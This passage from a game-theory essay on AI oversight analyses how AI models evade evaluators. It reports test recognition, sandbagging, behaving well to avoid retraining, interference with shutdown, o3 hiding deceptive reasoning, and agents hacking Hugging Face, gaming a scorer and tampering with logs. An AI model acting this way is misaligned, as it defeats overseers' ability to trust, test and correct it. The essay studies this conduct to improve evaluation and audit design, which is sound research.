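A developer may also warn that AI is becoming dangerous, and its rivals may suspect that it wants to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from 2026, describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

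The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, hysteresis being the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its position in the race, so it waits for too high a level of risk before acting, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe.

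Some invented numbers show how the two problems combine. Lab B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next models will be dangerous. If they are, Lab A will issue a warning nine times in ten. If they aren't, it will issue an exaggerated warning one time in twenty. After a warning, Lab B should put the probability of danger at

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

If Lab B thinks that Lab A would exaggerate half of the time, it puts the risk at only 0.17 after a warning. Now suppose that either lab would start a safety project at a risk of at least 0.2 if the other did too, but would act alone only at a risk of at least 0.8. Lab B then does not act alone even after the more credible warning, when it puts the risk at 0.67. If Lab A also puts the risk at 0.67, it waits too, although both labs would prefer to act together.

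According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. Lab A would have little reason to exaggerate if Lab B could soon repeat the test. But a lab that is close to verifying a warning is probably also close to finding the danger without help, so the warnings a rival most needs may be the hardest to make believable.

These results assume two labs that each have private evidence and fear losing a race. A regulator isn't racing, so the trap doesn't apply to it directly, but it may still suspect a lab of exaggerating, as David Sacks suspected Anthropic.

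Better evidence of danger might not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everyone can see. It may convince competitors that the danger is greater than they thought, but the winner still takes nearly everything, so the pressure to deploy first hardly changes. Competitors who trust themselves with the technology more than they trust their rivals may even speed up. In that model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to lead to new rules on liability or on sharing the winner's gains.

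### Test results that a developer can prove

A regulator can learn much more when a developer can withhold evidence but not fake it. Suppose an outside laboratory gives each model a safety score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, where 4 is the safest and each is equally likely. The developer can publish the certified score or stay silent, and it wants the regulator's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

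If the regulator learned nothing from silence, it would estimate a silent developer's score at the average, 2.5. Developers with a 3 or a 4 would do better by publishing, so only those with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent. A regulator that understood this would lower its estimate to 1.5. Developers with a 2 would then publish too. Only those with a 1 would be left, and they would gain nothing from silence because the regulator could infer their score.

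*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) traces this "unravelling" argument to work by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom in 1980 and 1981. The argument needs no equilibrium refinement. If every developer publishes, silence is off-path, but the regulator still can't attribute it to a score above 1. If the regulator did, a developer with a score of 1 would stay silent and the equilibrium would fail.

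Lou also lists the argument's assumptions: everyone knows that the sender has the information, the act of disclosing doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, and the observer can verify what the sender discloses. If publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.6, for example because the report reveals trade secrets, unravelling can stop early. A developer with a 2 would get 1.4 by publishing, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent alongside those with a 1.

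### Developers with nothing to show

Ronald Dye weakened the first assumption in 1985 by supposing that the sender may have no evidence. Let half of all developers have no score, perhaps because the laboratory hasn't reached them yet, and suppose they can't prove it. Their models would still score 2.5 on average. If developers with a 1 or a 2 hide among them, the regulator's estimate after silence is

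(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125) ≈ 2.2

A developer with a score of 2 does better by staying silent, while one with a score of 3 still publishes, so unravelling stops there. Two-thirds of the silent developers have no score to withhold. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of developers with a score.

| Developers with a score | Scores they withhold | Regulator's estimate after silence | Silent developers hiding a score |
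|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 and 2 | 2.4 | 11% |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Silence can therefore reveal almost nothing or prove that the developer has the worst result, depending on how likely the developer was to have a result at all. A developer with a score of 2 publishes it if more than two-thirds of developers have scores. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) describe this as Dye's general finding that senders disclose less selectively when they are more likely to have evidence.

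Their own model gives the opposite result. Each generation receives some evidence, may inherit more from the generation before, and chooses what to pass on. Everyone wants their successors to be optimistic. As messages become more and more likely to arrive, people end up hiding everything except the most favourable kind of evidence. In Dye's model a sender has at most one result, so publishing it proves that nothing else is hidden, whereas in this model each extra good result passed on also suggests another period in which bad results may have arrived. A regulator should therefore be careful with a developer that has run a long series of tests, since it could publish a selection of good results while hiding many bad ones.

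Refinements don't help much here either. In one of Antić and Pei's equilibria, people pass on only the second-best kind of evidence, because their successors would take the best kind as a sign that many bad results were hidden. Antić and Pei know of no standard refinement that rules out this equilibrium. They add their own condition that replacing a worse result with a better one must make the successor more optimistic.

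Lou studies a sender who can keep running tests in private and can't prove that he has shown every result. In his example, a professor wants a pay rise from a dean, who thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the professor's research is good. The dean gives a small rise if that probability reaches 0.4 and a large one if it reaches 0.8. If the dean could see every test, the professor would choose one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight, because a pass would raise the probability to exactly 0.4. But if testing is private, a professor who passed would go on to a harder test and mention it only if he passed that too. A dean who hears only about the first test then suspects that he failed the second. To be believed, the professor has to start with a test that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. Passing it raises the probability to 0.8, and he then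 has nothing to gain from further testing.

Before taking silence as bad news, a regulator needs to know that the developer probably had a result and could have proved it, and how much the developer would have lost by publishing. The regulator also needs to know how many tests the developer ran and whether the developer wanted to look good to this audience. A company that hopes for government help with security might prefer to look vulnerable, so it could be withholding a good score.

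### Changes to safety policies that developers didn't mention

Developers' safety policies offer a test of the unravelling argument. A company knows when it has changed its policy, can easily describe the change, and can prove it by pointing to the two versions. It should therefore announce every improvement, and readers should treat any unannounced change as a weakening.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of its changes, and Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would have learned of each material change.

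Of the 392 material changes in these eight pairs, the accounts failed to identify 252 (64 per cent) under a strict standard, which requires an account to make clear which commitment changed and in what direction. Under a lenient standard, which requires an account only to mention the kind of commitment involved, the figure was 118 (30 per cent). For example, when Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it removed the figure of "2x" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

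Under the strict standard, developers were silent about 70 per cent of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Silence is therefore associated with bad news, as the theory predicts, but the theory can't explain why developers also failed to mention about half of their improvements. The association is too weak to be of much use to a reader. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of all changes of these two kinds (187 of 241) and 82 per cent of the silent ones (130 of 158). A reader who knew only that a commitment had changed should already have expected a weakening, and learning that the developer hadn't mentioned the change makes a weakening only slightly more likely.

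Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a list of changes may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments, but this wouldn't explain why they overlook weakenings more often. The figures are also limited because language models did much of the coding, no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, and other models often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. With different coders, the main rates moved by a few points, but weakenings still outnumbered strengthenings.

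Anthropic's 2026 revision, which dropped its pledge to pause, shows how a company can be open about a large change and silent about smaller ones. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard. It publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its revisions, but not for this one. With a redline, readers don't have to infer anything from silence, though they still have to work out which edits matter.

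### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises they made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The companies' average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

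A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so the company may have broken its promise or may have kept it without publishing the evidence. The companies had promised to publish only reports on their models. The conditions for unravelling help identify which zeros are worrying.

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, and the average was 17 per cent. (The study's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but with eleven zeros and no company above 66.7 per cent, the average can't exceed 21.) Some of these companies largely don't develop models, so they may have had little to report. For others, describing their defences in detail could have helped thieves. Silence for either reason isn't strong evidence of poor security.

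Eight companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws in their systems. Silence is a worse sign here, because a company that offers a reward wants people to know about it. If the researchers found no sign of a reward, the company probably either didn't offer one or offered one that attracted few reports. All 16 companies, by contrast, reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

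High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received credit because they made no models that produce either.

### When the ability to disclose does harm

An attacker can draw the same conclusions from silence as a regulator can. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which an AI system tries to help a defender, but its ability to speak leaves the defender worse off. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which and can publicly prove it, and the attacker then chooses how to attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

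| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2.

With the AI present, a strong defender does better if the AI reveals its strength, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The AI therefore always reveals when the defender is strong, so the attacker treats silence as proof of weakness and responds to it with a major attack. The defender now gets 3 half of the time and −10 otherwise, an average of −3.5. The AI can't prevent this by deciding case by case whether to stay silent, because once it knows the defender is strong, revealing that is always the better choice. It would have to commit in advance to staying silent,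 which would restore the payoff of 2.

Advice that only the defender hears can also do harm. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, a defender without the AI avoids a risky guess and gets a payoff of 3. With this advice, the defender can guess correctly, but an attacker who expects this chooses a different action, and the defender gets only 2.

Dye's friction changes the result of the first game. Suppose the AI knows the defender's type only half of the time and can't prove its ignorance when it doesn't. If the AI stays silent, the attacker believes the defender is strong with probability 1/3, and the minor attack is again the attacker's best choice. The defender gets 3 in the quarter of cases where the AI can prove that the defender is strong and 2 in the rest. The average is 2.25, which is more than the defender would get without the AI. The AI harms the defender only if it knows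 the defender's type more than two-thirds of the time.

Companies that guard model weights are in a similar position. If every company with strong security published proof of it, thieves would know that the silent ones were easier targets. A regulator would learn more about how well a company protects its weights by asking for evidence in confidence than by treating public silence as an admission of weak security.

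## Reading a model's unexpected behaviour in tests

An evaluator can get far more evidence from an AI model than a regulator can get from its developer. The evaluator can run the model thousands of times, vary the situation slightly and often read its written reasoning. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

The sender is now the model, and the observer is an evaluator that decides whether to deploy it. The model is again either aligned or misaligned, but these labels need not imply that it has desires. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that it is enough for a model to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, whatever produces the behaviour. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had no desires, but it detected emissions tests and cut emissions during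 them.

### When a misaligned model would misbehave

Suppose a model can take a harmful action, such as planting a security flaw in code that a user has asked for. In an invented example, a misaligned model gains 1 from this if the situation is real. If it is a test, the evaluator catches the model and retrains it, and the model loses 4. Behaving well brings 0 either way. If the model thinks the probability of a test is p, it expects

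(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

from misbehaving. This is positive only if p is below 0.2, so a model that thinks there is even a one in four chance of a test behaves well. In general, the cutoff is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

An aligned model has no incentive to take the harmful action. When a misaligned model assigns a probability above 20 per cent to being tested, both types therefore pool on good behaviour, and a clean result gives no evidence about which type the model is. If 5 per cent of models are misaligned, the probability that a given model is misaligned stays at 5 per cent however many such tests it passes. If the test were realistic enough for 30 per cent of misaligned models to misbehave, passing it would lower that probability to about 3.6 per cent.

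Misaligned models may also differ in how much they have to lose. A model might lose only 0.5 if the evaluator catches it, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it anyway. It misbehaves whenever p is below 0.67, which includes every case in which the first model would. D1's reasoning applies here if we replace the chance of trust with the chance that the situation is real, so the evaluator should attribute a harmful action to the model with less to lose. Tests therefore tend to miss misaligned models with more to lose and catch those with less. As before, this comparison assumes that both types have the same expectations, and it fails if the model with more to lose is also better at recognising tests.

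In the extreme case described by Kovařík and colleagues, a model is strategic, always recognises a test and cares only about what happens after deployment. Tests of such a model provide no evidence about how it will behave once deployed. They can still establish a lower bound on its capabilities, since a model can't fake a skill it lacks.

The same paper reproduces an early example from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model. The model had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the exercise looked like a test of its ethics, and gave the right answers. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have thought the model honest, but its written reasoning suggests that its honesty depended partly on recognising the test.

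### Tests that a model cannot tell from deployment

The loss of 4 was an assumption. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, derive the loss from the model's preference for being deployed.

1. The evaluator gives the model N tests that look exactly like the real task. In each, the model can take a good action or a bad one.
2. The model remembers nothing from one test to the next, which game theorists call imperfect recall. An evaluator could arrange this by running fresh copies.
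3. The evaluator looks at the results and decides whether to deploy the model. If it does, the model faces the task again, without knowing that this time it is real.

If the model is deployed, the evaluator and an aligned model each get G from a good action and −1 from a bad one. A misaligned model gets R from the bad action and −1 from the good one. If the model is not deployed, everyone gets 0.

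Because the misaligned model can't tell the situations apart, it has to take the good action with the same probability, g, in all of them. Suppose the evaluator deploys only models that take the good action in every test. A misaligned model that always behaves well will be deployed and then lose 1, while one that always misbehaves will never be deployed. It does better by mixing, with an expected payoff of

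gᴺ × [R(1 − g) − g]

which is highest when

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The table gives the results for R = 4. The last column assumes that half of all models were misaligned before testing.

| Number of tests | Probability of a good action each time | Chance that a misaligned model passes every test | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 12% |
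| 10 | 73% | 4% | 4% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

More tests make the misaligned model behave better in each one, but they also give it more chances to slip, and the second effect is always larger. Chen and colleagues call this screening. They also find a disciplining effect, in which a misaligned model that passes behaves as well after deployment as it did in the tests. In this example, it never takes the good action more than 80 per cent of the time, because above that rate deployment would have negative value for it.

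The evaluator needs no equilibrium refinement to interpret a bad action here. Misaligned models misbehave some of the time in equilibrium, so the action is on the equilibrium path, and the evaluator can use Bayes' rule to conclude that the model is misaligned. This certainty depends on assuming that aligned models never misbehave by accident.

If a good action is valuable enough, the evaluator may want to deploy even a model it knows is misaligned. With G = 1, deployment is worthwhile if the model behaves well more than half of the time, and a misaligned model with R = 4 would be willing to behave well up to 80 per cent of the time. An evaluator that could commit to a rule would set the required share of good actions just under 80 per cent. With enough tests, nearly all misaligned models would meet that standard, and each would be worth about 0.6 to the evaluator. This fails without commitment.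 If deploying a misaligned model were clearly worthwhile, the evaluator would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the model would have no reason to behave well. In the remaining equilibrium, the misaligned model behaves well exactly half of the time, and the evaluator gains nothing from deploying it.

This case matters less when the possible harm is large. If a bad action does 100 times as much harm as a good action does good, G is 0.01, and the evaluator would deploy a known misaligned model only if it behaved well more than 99 per cent of the time. Screening is then the better aim unless R is above 100.

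If the model remembers its earlier tests, however, testing is useless in any equilibrium. Such a model can detect when it has passed the last test the evaluator could possibly run, and a misaligned one will certainly misbehave at that point. A clean record by then is no evidence of alignment, so an evaluator that would not have deployed the model without testing still won't deploy it. An evaluator that could commit to a random number of tests would do as well as with a forgetful model, but it would sometimes have to deploy a model when a misaligned one was certain to misbehave.

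How much repeated tests reveal also depends on how much a misaligned model loses by behaving well. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. Again, half of all models are misaligned. If a misaligned model planted flaws in a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, a clean record would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that the assistant was misaligned. But if the model chose its own rate, couldn't recognise tests, and lost nothing by writing sound code after deployment, it would plant a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, so a clean record would leave a 27 per cent chance that the assistant was misaligned.

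Running 10,000 tests instead would leave the chance of passing at 37 per cent, because the model would become ten times as careful. The extra tests would still cut the number of flaws in 10,000 real uses from about ten to about one. When a misaligned model loses nothing by behaving well, more tests improve its behaviour but don't reveal its type.

### When the model recognises some tests

Few tests look exactly like real use. Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work when a model has some ability to recognise tests, provided every sign it might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. Deployment would be worth less than nothing to a misaligned model that behaved too well after every sign. With R = 4, such a model must therefore misbehave at least one time in five after at least one sign. If that sign appears at random in 1 per cent of tests,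 each test has at least a 0.2 per cent chance of catching the model, and the evaluator may need about 2,300 tests to be 99 per cent sure of catching it.

The result fails if some signs appear only in deployment. Suppose the model sees proof that it has been deployed with probability q, and otherwise can't be sure. It could behave well in all other cases and misbehave only when it had proof. After deployment it would then expect

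4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1

which is positive if q is above 0.2. When tests are numerous, this is also the misaligned model's best policy. The evaluator sees only good behaviour, and further tests add nothing. If q is below 0.2, the model can't afford to wait for proof, so enough tests will catch it.

Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make harm as small as the evaluator likes. The evaluator must also be able to recognise a bad action. Chen and colleagues expect this to be easier for a mathematical proof than for a long business plan, which is also harder to simulate. Their method may work least well for the most valuable uses of AI.

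### Poor scores on dangerous tasks

Evaluators also test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because it is sandbagging, which means hiding the ability. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model benefits from sandbagging. In a survival bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards, and the game can end early.

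In their example, a misaligned model faces 50 tasks and chooses among five actions, which score 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4 danger points on average. The model values these points. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluator withdraws it; otherwise, it can act freely for a further period. With a limit of 200 and a free period of 100 tasks, the model can score about 7,840 points after the evaluation if it stays below 200 during it. Its best policy is therefore to choose the safest action most of the time, although the other actions score far more. With a limit of 1,000, it takes the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then becomes more careful.

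Dyer and colleagues then try to tell the two types apart from their scores alone. They compare how likely a series of scores would be from a model hiding its ability with how likely it would be from one that can only take the safest action. In simulations with a limit of 500, this comparison separates the types almost perfectly, however long the free period, because a model hiding its ability still uses some of the room below the limit and an incapable one can't. With a limit of 100, the comparison is nearly useless even when the free period lasts only 100 tasks, because the capable model has to act just like the incapable one.

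A strict limit therefore produces pooling, and it can also be unfair to harmless models. The incapable model averages 2.4 points a task, or 120 over the evaluation, so it would often exceed a limit of 100 and fail.

The method assumes that the evaluator knows how likely each score is under each action, and that the model doesn't expect anyone to analyse its pattern of scores. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated model might take that analysis into account, in which case evaluators would need better detection methods.

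### Behaving well to avoid retraining

A model might behave well to avoid retraining as well as to get deployed. An economics graduate student has posted a toy model of this online. The AI's type is a number that measures how far its preferences are from the trainer's. The AI acts once, the trainer infers its type and retrains it accordingly, and the AI acts again with its new preferences. The original AI cares about both actions, so it has a reason to choose a first action that looks more aligned than the one it would prefer.

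The main result is that, unless the AI discounts the future heavily, every equilibrium involves some pooling. Suppose types run from 0 to 10, with 0 fully aligned. If every type halves its first action, type 6 acts at 3, but it could pass for type 5 by acting at 2.5. If every type instead cuts its action by four-fifths, type 6 acts at 1.2, and the same reduction of 0.5, to 0.7, would let it pass for type 3.5. The more all types disguise themselves, the more each gains from a little extra disguise, so the types can't fully separate in equilibrium.

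A trainer that commits to limited retraining can learn more, because the AI then has less to lose by revealing its type. Without such a commitment, the trainer would use everything it learned against the AI's original preferences. The student hasn't published the proof, so the pooling result is still unverified, though the argument for it is plausible.

The student also suggests that a developer could look for strategic behaviour by creating several AIs with different preferences, telling them about the game, and seeing whether they choose the same action. But good training would also make the AIs act alike, so the developer would need other evidence that their preferences still differed.

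### Who has the private information in the off-switch game

In papers on whether an AI would let people switch it off, the human has the hidden information, so these papers fit this problem less well than they may seem to. In the off-switch model of Benavoli and colleagues mentioned earlier, for example, the AI wants to serve the human's preferences and defers to her, which lets her switch it off.

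Suppose a proposed action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2. Deferring to a human who always knows the action's value is worth 0.6, because she would stop the action if it were harmful. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 − e, so the AI should still defer if e is below 0.4. But an AI that is certain the action is worth 1 expects 1 from acting and 1 − e from deferring, so it should act alone if the human ever makes mistakes.

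Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this and check it in 1,000 simulations, in which the AI learns from 30 imperfect choices. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. They also show that the human generally has no reason to mislead the AI, since both want the same outcome.

An observer can't infer a misaligned type from any of this, because the AI in the game has no hidden aims. But the papers do suggest adding another type to the evaluator's list, an AI that shares the human's aims but is too sure it knows them. Such an AI might resist being switched off just as a misaligned one would.

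*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also makes the human the sender. It treats shutdown as a separate problem and proposes that an instruction to shut down should have absolute priority over any task. To judge an AI from its response to such an instruction, an evaluator would have to treat the AI as the sender and ask what each type of AI would lose by obeying.

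### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, used the resulting record to build a game-theoretic model of the attack. About 1,200 agents had found an unsanctioned message board, and 684 of them joined in.

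An analyst who knew only the payoffs might have used the intuitive criterion to infer that the agents wanted a high score and were looking for answers. The test scored each agent's answer to a task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and an agent might hope to find solutions at Hugging Face. Stealing them could benefit an agent that wanted a high score, but not one that wanted only to complete its task honestly.

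The agents' records support the first half of that conclusion but complicate the second. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce a correct answer to any task. They doubted that the scorer would accept these answers, because they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, published under the same title, describes days of coordinated effort to make the scorer accept the agents' cheating. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the investigators classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as also seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Graber points out that these aims are compatible, since a legitimate solution would satisfy a strict scorer.

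An analyst who knew how the scorer really worked would have had more trouble explaining the attack. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack could not improve any agent's score. If the analyst had applied the intuitive criterion to the true payoffs, it would have ruled out both the honest agent and the one that wanted a high score, leaving no explanation. The agents had relied on the benchmark's published description, which included a check on how answers were obtained. Their inference was reasonable but wrong about the version they faced. To explain the attack, an analyst needed to know what the agents believed about the scorer.

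Graber's model makes this belief central. An agent joins only if it thinks a strict check is likely enough, and the cutoff has the form

h / (h + s)

where h is the risk the agent sees in attacking and s measures how far it and the others could influence the evidence the scorer would use. If h is 1 and s is 4, the cutoff is 0.2. If the agents then make a discovery that raises s to 9, it falls to 0.1, and an agent that puts the chance of a strict check at 0.15 now joins. (These numbers are invented.) Agents with the same aims may therefore join at different times because their beliefs differ. Graber fitted the model to the incident afterwards, and it does not explain the discoveries themselves, which came from a small group of agents.

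The misaligned model in the earlier example behaved well if it suspected a test, because it cared only about real situations. In this incident, the agents at OpenAI misbehaved because they were in a test and were trying to satisfy a scorer. Suppose such a model gains 1 from taking a harmful shortcut in a test and loses 4 from taking it in real use. It will take the shortcut only if it thinks the probability of a test is above 0.8. An evaluator that sees misbehaviour in an obvious test should therefore suspect a model that wants a high score, while misbehaviour in a situation that looks real would point more towards a model with aims of its own. Either kind can do real damage, as the incident did to Hugging Face.

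The 684 attackers were copies of a small number of models, facing similar tasks and reading the same board, so they should not be counted as 684 pieces of evidence. The investigators' classification also depends on what the agents wrote, and written reasoning can mislead. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs of such reasoning but kept the behaviour. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, which is another reason to treat the records with care. Even so, the records revealed a belief that nobody could have worked out from the scoring rules.

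### Whether a trained model has stable payoffs

All these calculations assume that a model has fixed payoffs that explain its behaviour in different situations. An analyst can estimate a company's payoffs from its owners, contracts and accounts, but a model's behaviour is shaped by training and may depend on details that no reasonable set of payoffs would include.

An agent can have consistent payoffs without conscious aims. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved simple digital organisms and tried to eliminate those that reproduced quickly. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during test periods and quickly otherwise. They did no reasoning, but an observer who treated them as avoiding detection would have predicted their behaviour well. Training could shape a model in a similar way, but predicting its behaviour this way may fail in situations unlike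 those that shaped it.

Some evidence suggests models' apparent payoffs shift. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers normally intend the system prompt to take precedence, so a model that weighed obedience against finishing its task should have resisted less when the instruction was there. Newer models may behave differently from these 2025 ones, but the result shows that an evaluator can't infer a model's payoffs from an instruction's authority.

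The Hugging Face agents also varied in whether they joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent joined, but not all. Graber attributes this to differences in the agents' beliefs about the scorer. Small differences in what each agent had read may instead have changed what it was trying to do. Only the first explanation allows all the agents to have the same payoffs.

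METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. If training had rewarded a specific habit, the model would resemble the behavioural type from the first section. D1 and divinity would not help then, because the model's behaviour would not depend on the expected response.

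An evaluator can check whether a model's payoffs are stable before relying on them. Suppose a model misbehaves when the evidence suggests a 10 per cent chance of a test but not when it suggests 30 per cent. This fits the cutoff of 0.2 in the first example. The evaluator can then reword the task without changing what is at stake. If the cutoff stays roughly the same, the payoffs are a useful description of the model. If the model now misbehaves at 50 per cent but not at 10, the payoffs are not a useful description, and the evaluator would do better to record how often the model misbehaves in each kind of situation.

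## Designing oversight so that different types act differently

An overseer that can't tell the types apart by watching them may be able to change the game so that they act differently. In the running example, an opportunist copies the cautious developer's delay when delaying earns trust, because trust is worth 4 to it and the delay lowers its payoff by only 2. An overseer that changes either number, or makes trust less certain, can stop the opportunist from delaying while the cautious developer is still willing to.

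### Three quantities an overseer can change

The overseer inspects any developer that keeps to schedule, so that developer's payoff is 0. A type therefore delays only if it expects a positive payoff from delaying. Each row below changes only one quantity. The overseer trusts every developer that delays unless otherwise noted.

| Quantity | Change | Cautious type's payoff from delaying | Opportunist's payoff from delaying |
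|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of imitation | A delay lowers the opportunist's payoff by 5 instead of 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Value of trust | Trust is worth 1.5 instead of 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Observer's response | The overseer trusts only 40% of developers that delay | 0.6 | −0.4 |

An overseer could increase the loss from imitation by asking for proof that the chips reserved for the run are idle or doing safety work. This would hurt an opportunist that wanted the chips for products more than it would hurt a developer that wanted the safety work anyway. The overseer could also reduce the reward for seeming cautious by relaxing oversight for three months instead of three years. A smaller reward makes a delay better evidence of caution, as long as the reward still exceeds the cautious type's own loss of 1.

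Random trust works only if the overseer keeps to the rule after opportunists have stopped delaying. The overseer then inspects 60 per cent of the cautious developers solely to discourage opportunists from imitating them.

The last two changes also need fairly precise knowledge of developers' payoffs, because trust has to be worth between 1 and 2, or the chance of trust has to be between 1/4 and 1/2. An audit leaves more room for error, because an accurate one lowers only the opportunist's payoff.

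### An audit after a delay

Suppose the overseer announces that it will audit some of the developers that delay, chosen at random, and trust all of them except those an audit exposes. An audit always exposes an opportunist, whose payoff then falls by 10 in total: 4 from the lost trust and 6 from a fine. If the probability of an audit is a, an opportunist that delays expects

4 − 2 − 10a = 2 − 10a

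which is negative once a exceeds 0.2. The cautious type still gets 3, so above that rate only cautious developers delay and the types separate. The overseer's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.3 per developer, before the expense of the audits.

With 1,000 developers and an audit probability of 0.25, only the 300 cautious ones delay, and the overseer audits 75 of them, so it never catches an opportunist. A finance ministry that judged the programme by its findings might cut it, and the opportunists would then start delaying again.

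The overseer has the same temptation if it hasn't committed in advance. Suppose each audit lowers its payoff by 0.1. If opportunists never delayed, the overseer would stop auditing to avoid that loss. In the equilibrium where developers do delay, the overseer audits one delay in five, and one opportunist in 21 delays. One in ten of the developers that delay is then an opportunist, compared with half in the semi-separating equilibrium without audits. Commitment helps the overseer, but it still gains a good deal from auditing without it.

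Now suppose the audit wrongly fails one in five cautious developers, and the loss from failing is still 10. Of the 75 that the overseer audits, 15 fail. Each cautious developer's expected payoff from delaying drops from 3 to 2.5, and the overseer inspects 15 developers that it should have trusted. The overseer can work out that all 15 are cautious, because no opportunist delayed, but it has to punish them anyway. If it let them off, opportunists would expect the same leniency and start delaying.

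An audit may also miss an opportunist. If an audit exposes an opportunist with probability d and wrongly fails a cautious developer with probability e, the overseer must audit at a rate above 0.2/d. At that threshold, a cautious developer loses 2e/d on average.

| Chance of exposing an opportunist | Chance of failing a cautious developer | Audit rate needed | Cautious developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
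| 100% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 0.8 |
| 25% | 20% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 20% | Impossible | – |

A larger fine would allow fewer audits, but it wouldn't reduce the average loss in the last column. Fewer cautious developers would fail an audit by mistake, but each one that did would lose more.

### When nobody knows how many audits the inspector can do

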